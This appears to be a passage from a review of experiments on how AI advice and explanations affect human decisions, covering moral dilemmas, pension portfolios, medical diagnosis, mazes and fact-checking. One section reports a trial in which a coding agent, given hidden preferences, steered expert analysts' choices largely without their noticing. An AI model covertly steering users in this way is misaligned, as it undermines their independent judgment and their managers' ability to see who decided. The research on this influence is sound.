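standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 173 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 173) ≈ 4.7 points

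95% interval = −7 ± 1.96 × 4.7 ≈ −16 to +2 points

The data are therefore compatible with the argument making no difference, making people 16 points less likely to accept the sacrifice, or making them 2 points more likely to accept it.

The same calculation works for the last column of the table, which measures the influence of the advice in both directions. Averaged over ChatGPT and the moral adviser, the difference was 6.5 points smaller with an argument than without one, with a 95% interval for the change from about −16 to +3 points. A large increase in influence from the argument is therefore unlikely, but a substantial decrease remains possible, so the result doesn't show that advice was equally influential with and without an argument. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose the smallest difference that matters and find an interval that lay entirely within that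 margin in either direction.

These intervals assume that the groups were comparable, but the experiment's exclusion rule makes this less certain. After the judgment, the researchers asked participants who had advised them and what the advice was, and excluded anyone who got either question wrong. They had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But reading the advice could affect who passed, and excluding people on that basis can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

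The uneven group sizes are somewhat concerning. In the final sample, 681 people received advice in favour of pushing and 588 received advice against it. If each person was equally likely to receive either kind, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a hundred experiments. More people may have failed the questions when the advice opposed pushing.

Someone who barely reads the advice will judge by their own views and may misremember the recommendation, so dropping such people would make the advice look more influential than it was. Dropping them could also bias the comparison between argued and bare advice. If several sentences of argument make a recommendation easier to remember, more of the people it did not influence would pass the questions and stay in the argued groups, making argued advice look weaker than it was. The argued groups did end up somewhat larger, with 666 people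 against 603, though chance could explain this. Analysing everyone who received advice would avoid the problem.

### Pension portfolios with and without a rationale

A financial choice can also lack a single right answer, because people differ in how much risk they want. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short rationale changes how much an AI's advice influences such a choice. The 400 participants were employed adults in South Korea who had workplace pensions and chose their own investments. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio from an AI system, and could then revise their own. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won based on a simulation of their final portfolio's performance, so both risk and return affected their earnings.

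The researchers had asked two OpenAI models for a portfolio 100 times each and used each model's most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was aggressive, with 30% in one of the two riskiest products, while GPT-4o's was conservative, with 40% in the two safest. Participants saw one of these portfolios at random, without learning which model it came from. Half of the participants also saw a paragraph below the table that explained in general terms how the portfolio balanced stability against return.

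Choi and colleagues measured influence by placing every portfolio on a line with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The two groups' average final portfolios would have been 1 apart if everyone had copied the advice and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. The actual distance, adjusted for people's starting portfolios, was 0.37, so the advice had a considerable but partial effect. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the advice. The average weight of advice was 0.41, close to the 0.43 in Musso and Kappes's investment experiments.

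The choice of model mainly changed how much risk people took with their pensions. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended with an expected annual return 1.2 percentage points higher than those who saw the conservative one, and with volatility 2.1 points higher. The Sharpe ratio, which measures how much extra return a portfolio offers for its volatility, did not differ detectably between the groups.

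The distance was 0.32 without the rationale and 0.41 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The trolley results fit on the same scale because they also come from randomly giving people opposite advice. A difference of 100 points in approval would mean that everyone followed the advice.

| | Influence of bare advice | Influence of advice with reasons | Change, with 95% interval |
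|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley dilemma, average of both advisers | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.07 (−0.16 to +0.03) |
| Pension portfolio | 0.32 | 0.41 | +0.09 (−0.04 to +0.22) |

Neither experiment detected an effect of giving reasons. The trolley experiment makes a large increase in the advice's influence unlikely, but the pension experiment leaves the question unresolved because its interval includes an increase of 0.22, which would make the advice about two thirds more influential. If the true increase were the 0.09 that Choi and colleagues estimated, an experiment would need roughly 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

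The experiments also differed in whether participants gave an answer before seeing the advice. In the trolley experiment, people gave a single judgment after reading the advice, and one sentence was enough to sway many of them. The pension investors had already built a portfolio, which appeared on the screen next to the AI's, and they moved less than halfway toward the AI's version. Because they resisted the advice more, there was more room for a good argument to have an effect.

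The rationale may have been too weak an argument to do this. It drew on the product table that participants could already see, and everyone with the same recommendation read the same paragraph, so it could not discuss a person's own portfolio. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% were right by the researchers' calculation. A chatbot that knew the person's portfolio could have pointed out the mistake. The experiment shows little about how persuasive such a personalised argument would be.

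### Expert analysts and an agent with a randomly chosen opinion

The participants in both experiments were mostly laypeople who read one fixed piece of advice. Experts who work with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing and running code, receive advice throughout a conversation and can question it. Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), which introduces a trial of this kind, describes the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

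Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They estimated the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

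The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation. Participants had to choose:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' results directly, with adjustments for their differences, or to compare how much their results changed over time;
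- whether to assess the programme for all of the cooperative's members or only for the farms enrolled in it;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions gave the agent this preference. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026; German for "Experts follow the agent without noticing"), they also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

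Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the scale in the table above, this is an influence of 0.72, higher than in either of the other experiments. Participants often had no stated view for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

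The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When it favoured one option, the share of participants choosing that option rose by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, by influencing earlier decisions that shaped the estimate behind it. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned, the randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Turner concludes that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on choices that its author barely considered.

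When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated points that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The low rate of mentions may partly reflect the questions, since someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for using that measure, even if they remember who suggested it. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, but a manager reading their justifications would have little idea how much the agent had contributed.

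This resembles the after-the-fact justification that Krügel and colleagues proposed, but it is also how people would behave if the agent's arguments had convinced them. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no group whose agent recommended an option without arguing for it. Participants might have chosen the same options after a bare recommendation, as people did in the trolley experiment, and used the agent's arguments only when they had to explain their choices. The agent also wrote the code, so accepting its preferred option may have been the easiest way to continue. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

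It would also be informative to test a group whose agent makes the best case for both options before stating its preference. The agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so its arguments could be honest and still give participants a one-sided view of the decision.

It is also unclear how far the trial's result applies elsewhere, because it used one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had no more than two years of professional experience in analysis. Another limitation is that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. This matters more for the borderline result on the final recommendation than for the effect on the analytical decisions, which is so large that it is unlikely to come from flexible analysis.

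The 86% is not over-reliance, because both options were defensible. In the trial, coin flips gave different participants' agents different preferences, but when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This is the larger concern, because if many analysts follow the same ordinary agent as readily as these participants did, they will tend to make the same debatable choices, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

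## Explanations when the advice may be right or wrong

When a question has a right answer, an experiment can test whether reasons make people follow advice more often or more selectively, which the trolley and pension experiments could not do. Researchers once hoped that explanations would make people more selective and so reduce over-reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several authors who argued that explanations should help users spot wrong answers. Experiments from around 2021, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions, did not show this benefit.

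Most of that earlier work used specialised systems that sorted cases into categories. Chatbots made the question more pressing because they give reasons by default and write them fluently even when the answer is wrong. Most explanations in the newer experiments give reasons why a recommendation is right. The main exceptions are heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the system's output.

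### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 decisions. Each student read 15 written cases and had to pick the right drug from five. Before and after seeing the AI's advice, the student spread 100 percentage points over the five drugs, and was paid more for putting points on the right one. The advice came from GPT-4o, which chose the right drug in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also read a paragraph of medical reasoning for it.

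The table shows the average probability that students finally put on the right drug:

| | Bare recommendation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The abstract of an undated draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the changes as +4.3 and −4.6 points, but the draft's results table has the same figures as the table above. Because the AI was right in nearly three quarters of cases, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall.

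When students and the AI disagreed, explanations moved students toward the AI by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, which suggests they did not help students judge the advice. If the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, adding an explanation raised the final probability students gave the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%, or 13.8 points. If the student was right and the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%, or 14.4 points. The four percentages resemble Schemmer and colleagues' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but they use probabilities instead of counting how often students switched answers.

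Khanna and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. They measured how far each student's probability estimates moved, and found that explanations increased this movement almost three times as much for wrong advice as for right advice. But students often agreed with right advice before they saw it, which left them less room to move. Cases where students initially disagreed with the advice mostly avoid this problem, and they suggest that students' ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same.

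Explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 percentage points of over-reliance that Khanna and colleagues estimated. The researchers calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the changes in students' answers. When right advice came with an explanation, students behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, about 15 points above its true accuracy. When it came without one, they behaved as if the AI were 83.9% accurate.

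Half of the students saw the AI's two favoured drugs with a percentage for each, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered the probability students put on the right drug by 6.6 points if they saw percentages and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues infer that explanations turn stated uncertainty into false certainty. But the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw both percentages and an explanation still put slightly more probability on the right drug (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (10.4%).

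In an exploratory analysis, students with above-average skill and below-average confidence fared worst. Explanations lowered their performance by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 3.6 points when it was right. Khanna and colleagues therefore propose giving explanations only to less competent doctors. They compare an estimated gain of 4.7 points from this approach with 3.3 points from explaining everything to everyone, but the 4.7 points is the gain among the less competent half only. If the other half received no explanations, the average gain over all doctors would be about 2.4 points, so on these figures explaining everything to everyone would be better.

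A smaller trial of 111 novice medical students was less favourable to explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

People without medical training showed the same rise in acceptance in a study of skin images that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 623 people judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same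 diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a model that can read images.

The table shows how much the AI's help changed accuracy:

| What accompanied the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

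The four formats have the same order in both columns, so the format that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, any change in accuracy was also a change in how often users accepted the advice. Compared with the prediction and confidence alone, the written explanation raised acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points and of wrong advice by 6.5 points. The additional harm was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

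Written explanations still came with the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction and confidence alone, because the AI was right so often. On these figures, the explanations would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, similarly says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts did better because they relied more on the AI, which happened to be very good.

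Laypeople could not easily see which written explanations were poor. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was about 12 points higher with a written explanation than with an equally poor heatmap. When the AI was wrong, its written explanations rarely cited invented features. More often they cited genuine criteria that the image only partly met. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between its two halves.

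### Physicians and proposal evaluators

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to type as many as three possible diagnoses for each image. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were right. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points, while wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation.

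In Zewe's article, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. The physicians' results are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true, because they gave so few right answers at the start that they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy.

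The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With the AI's help, about 33% of their first diagnoses were correct, far below the AI's 79%. Their accuracy over all three diagnoses rose much more, from 16% to about 60%, which suggests that many listed the AI's answer second or third. A person who gives all advice little weight will resist errors without necessarily recognising them.

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They classed participants as deferential if their only correct answers were on images the AI got right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the physicians. This measure partly reflects skill. Each participant saw only two or three wrong AI predictions, so someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would usually misdiagnose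 all of those images and count as deferential even without following the AI.

Adding written explanations to the AI's prediction and confidence did not make the physicians more accurate. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations may have helped the physicians judge when they were right, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor whose confidence matches their accuracy has a better idea of when to ask for a second opinion.

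Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* emphasises that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in this order. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the gap is a difference of about four people. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

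Outside medicine, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 228 evaluators. They made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real submissions to a challenge run by MIT Solve, which supports social projects. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to advance or reject each proposal, and the third saw both the recommendation and a written explanation. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

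Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version of the study, recommendations without explanations improved evaluators' decisions. Explanations made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. This increase was largest when the AI recommended rejection, and evaluators rejected substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a vendor's summary, adds that they also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. Evaluators thus followed more of the AI's rejection recommendations, both right and wrong, so acceptance again rose without evidence that they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

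The 2025 abstract differs in reporting that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. In both versions, adding explanations did not improve on recommendations alone. Comparing evaluators' decisions with the panel's is also a less decisive test than checking them against a diagnosis, because nobody yet knows which early-stage projects will succeed. An evaluator who disagrees with the panel may turn out to be right.

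Lane and colleagues attribute the result to people reading the explanation instead of checking the proposal. Wright says that explanations made "productive overrides" rarer, quoting their phrase for cases in which an evaluator rightly rejects the AI's advice. However, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier draft, reports that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's advice to reject a proposal on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially if they had an explanation. The evaluators chose how deeply to engage, so those who engaged more may have been more sceptical from the start.

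Some medical studies have found benefits from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 participants in an eye-tracking study diagnosed more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The size of the gain was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience. Participants worked in both conditions, so practice could account for some of the improvement if the explanations came later. In a review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured an effect on clinicians' decisions reported a positive one, and only one reported a negative one. These results weigh against those of the experiments above, but if the AI is accurate, explanations could also produce a positive overall effect by making clinicians accept its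 advice more often regardless of whether it is right.

### Higher confidence without higher accuracy

Explanations can change how people feel about an answer without improving the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation by showing the prediction first. In the first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 Raven puzzles, in which one panel of an abstract pattern is missing. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap.

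| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy further. There was plenty of room for improvement, since participants could see on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. But they had already decided whether to accept the prediction when the explanation appeared, so an explanation shown with the advice might have more influence. Part of the rise in confidence could also come from looking at the puzzle a third time, because there was no comparison group that did so without an explanation.

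In a second experiment, 100 people each attempted ten puzzles. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw the AI's prediction from the start, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a percentage for each possible answer. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6%, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

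Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of wrong predictions for which a person found the right answer anyway. It was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with percentages. The differences among the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

Each group had 20 people with four wrong predictions each, so the two rates represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. A difference that large would matter a great deal if it were real, and the result does not show that the four kinds of help were equally good for catching errors. But it does not prove that explanations hide errors either, because the gap is between the lowest and highest of four noisy figures.

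Even with a smaller p-value, the cause would still be unclear, because the two groups saw predictions from different models. The group with written explanations saw predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, while the group with percentages saw predictions from DCNet, a network for solving such puzzles. If DCNet's mistakes were easier to spot, its group would have recovered more often even without the percentages. Recovery also required solving the puzzle, so someone who rejected the AI's panel but chose another wrong one didn't count. People working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles.

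*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports another experiment, which varied how persuasive the written explanations were. The explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions at any level of persuasiveness. Some early evidence suggested that the more persuasive versions brought smaller benefits or made decisions worse.

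### Explanations that give errors away

An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong if they can see from it when the advice is wrong. Kim and colleagues looked for signs in explanations that alert people to wrong advice by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants became suspicious when statements in an explanation contradicted each other, and they looked for sources to check the explanation.

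The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. They prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

| Addition to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
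|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but by less than with explanations | Fell |

In general, explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, as in the medical studies, while sources helped people tell the two apart. People who had an explanation, sources or both were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which gave them fewer chances to discover that an answer was wrong.

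People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent, or even when there was no explanation. The contradictions arose naturally in the models' answers and were not added at random, so the questions where they occurred may have differed in other ways. A contradiction could also make people rely less on a right answer, so contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

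*Fool Me Once?* (2024) clarifies this condition by judging explanations separately from the advice they accompany. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. The advice came with a written explanation, a visual one, both or neither. Written explanations led to over-reliance. Explanations improved performance when they were good and the advice was right, or when they were flawed and the advice was wrong. They harmed performance when the advice was right but much of the explanation was wrong, or when the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct.

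Wrong advice can come with a correct explanation. Xu and colleagues' study includes a similar case, in which the explanation reasonably pointed out that a mole had two unequal halves, but the conclusion was wrong. A more accurate description of the image could therefore make the mistaken diagnosis harder to reject. Correcting factual errors in a model's explanations would not necessarily help users unless the model also made fewer mistakes in its recommendations.

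The best evidence that written explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong comes from the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which again used law school admission questions. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, which were right 60% of the time. Some also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human expert's explanation from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, or a percentage for each answer.

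| What accompanied the prediction | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Percentages | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanations followed more of its right predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones than people who saw only the predictions. If the explanations had merely made the AI's answers more persuasive, people would have corrected fewer wrong predictions. Accuracy rose by 24 points, about 16 from following right predictions and 8 from correcting wrong ones. This was also the only group that was more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time, though they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

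The groups were small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for the differences in error correction and in accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. Separate comparisons confirm the advantage in accuracy, but it's less certain that the differences in error correction were statistically significant. The result needs a larger replication, especially because it differs so much from what the same team found in its puzzle experiments.

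Differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast. A law school question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the picture, but may not know how irregular a harmless mole can be.

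## Explanations the user can check

The contrast between law school questions and moles fits a more general theory. According to this theory, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the advice less work than doing the task alone and more worthwhile than accepting the advice unchecked.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the system works, as long as it lets the user verify the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested an account of when people will bother to check.

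### What checking costs and what it is worth

The argument has four premises:

1. A person who receives a recommendation can accept it unchecked, do the task alone, or check the recommendation.
2. People tend to choose the option that offers the most in return for the effort.
3. Accepting takes almost no effort, but it lets every mistake through.
4. Checking a bare recommendation usually means doing the whole task.

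If people weigh the value of a right answer against the effort of getting it, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking the recommendation more worthwhile than accepting it unchecked or working alone. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a person who would pay 40 cents to avoid working it out, and the system is wrong 20% of the time. Accepting every recommendation is then worth 80 cents on average, and working alone is worth 60 cents.

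Now add an explanation that takes 5 cents' worth of effort to check. The person spends that effort every time, and spends another 40 cents' worth in the 20% of cases where the check reveals a mistake:

value of checking = $1 − $0.05 − (20% × $0.40) = $0.87

Checking has become the best option, but small changes can reverse this:

| Situation | Accept unchecked | Work alone | Check the explanation | Best option |
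|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $0.80 | $0.60 | $0.87 | Check |
| Explanation takes 30 cents of effort to check | $0.80 | $0.60 | $0.62 | Accept |
| Explanation takes 30 cents to check, right answer worth $3 | $2.40 | $2.60 | $2.62 | Check |
| Easy task: 3 cents to do, 3 cents to check | $0.80 | $0.97 | $0.96 | Work alone |
| System wrong only 5% of the time | $0.95 | $0.60 | $0.93 | Accept |

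The figures assume that a check reveals every mistake and that someone working alone always finds the right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments resembled the second row. Reading an AI's argument about a law school question, for example, takes about as much effort as reading the question.

The last row implies that explanations may fail to keep people alert as a system improves. People gain less from checking a more accurate system, so they have good reason to accept its few remaining mistakes. Guo and colleagues would not call this over-reliance, because a perfectly rational person would do the same.

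The second premise is the most disputed. Other researchers attribute over-reliance to biases, such as trusting advice more just because it comes with an explanation, or fixing on the first answer seen. If biases fully explained over-reliance, changing the effort or the reward should make little difference.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits connected to the start of a maze. The researchers chose mazes because they could make the task harder without requiring special knowledge. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

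| What the researchers changed | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Larger maze (25×25 instead of 10×10), bare recommendation | Rose |
| Highlighted route added, 10×10 or 25×25 maze | No detectable change |
| Highlighted route added, 50×50 maze | Fell |
| Route written out in words instead of highlighted, 25×25 or 50×50 maze | Rose |
| Highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, 50×50 maze | Fell to zero |
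| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per right answer, 50×50 maze | Fell |

The written explanation listed the steps ("left, left, up, right"). It contained the same information as the coloured line, but the reader had to trace the steps through the maze. People who saw it accepted about as many wrong recommendations as people who saw no explanation, so adding an explanation did not by itself increase over-reliance here. A list of directions is much less persuasive than a paragraph of medical reasoning, though, so this result does not rule out that explanations increase over-reliance in other settings.

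In the 50×50 mazes, highlighted routes also made people more accurate. This suggests that they got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The AI was usually right, so becoming more suspicious of all its advice would probably have made them less accurate.

The final study measured how much people valued explanations. The 76 participants chose repeatedly between a fixed reward of 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. In the 25×25 mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one. The difference was small, about 2 cents per maze, but it fits the other results, since the highlighted route was easier to check.

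Two predictions failed. The researchers expected highlighted routes to reduce over-reliance in the 25×25 mazes too, but found no clear effect. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. This is possible, but the theory does not specify in advance how hard a task must be, so it is compatible with almost any null result at intermediate difficulty. They also expected highlighting in the 50×50 mazes to make less difference to people who enjoy mental effort, but found no clear sign of this.

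The five studies are also not fully independent, because the second and third reused participants from the first as comparison groups. The zero for the blue route comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong recommendations. The benefit of highlighting in the largest mazes is better supported, since it appeared again among the 114 new participants in the payment study.

A bigger limitation is that the explanations contained a visible error whenever the recommendation was wrong and never when it was right. In the medical experiments, by contrast, wrong diagnoses often came with accurate descriptions of the image.

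### Hard to find or hard to judge

Mazes belong to a class of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld compare them with colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each border. When users can check answers this reliably, even an inaccurate system can be useful. If a system labels only 10% of images correctly but users can always tell which labels are correct, someone who gets 50% right alone will reach 55% by accepting the correct labels and labelling the other images themselves.

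Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let users check the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score was enough, without an explanation.

The split is striking, but the two researchers classified the studies after their results were published. They classed the law school questions used by Bansal and colleagues as a task that explanations did not help people check. Yet in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations had their best result on the same kind of question. Whether a user can check an answer seems to depend on the explanation as well as the task, which makes the theory harder to apply before the results are known.

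A decision can also be difficult because it has no single clear answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, point out that a large maze takes longer than a small one but still has one clear solution. A medical image may take no longer to read than any other and still leave several diagnoses plausible.

The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and identify each person's profession from a list of five, such as surgeon or professor. Participants saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged the same biographies without AI. For the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, the share choosing the most popular answer ranged from about 92% to 47%.

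Highlights helped people reject wrong predictions for easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose. In the fitted model, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction for the easiest biography were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. The benefit disappeared for biographies on which about 60% of people agreed. For the hardest ones, highlights may have increased over-reliance, but the evidence is weak. When Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the effect of highlights was not significant in any group.

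This is almost the reverse of the maze results, where explanations helped only with the hardest task. The two results can be reconciled, because a line through a maze lets the user see whether the answer is right. Highlighted words show only which words the model used, so a reader needs a good idea of the answer to recognise that the model used the wrong ones. But the cost-benefit account does not predict a benefit for easy biographies, since people could classify them alone with little effort. Zhang and colleagues had not expected this benefit either.

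### Evidence beside the answer

Explanations are more practical to check in fact-checking, because the system can show the documents behind its verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that opened in the same window. The AI was right about half of the claims. Participants could use its verdict or decide that the claim needed more research.

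One group also read reasons for the verdict. Another read an account of what made the system more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how people used the advice:

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
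| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

Participants read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Those who read less may have saved effort without losing anything, since the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant passages and discrimination stayed the same. But an explanation can quote selectively, and a user who doesn't open the document will not find out. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quoting would be harder to notice in longer documents.

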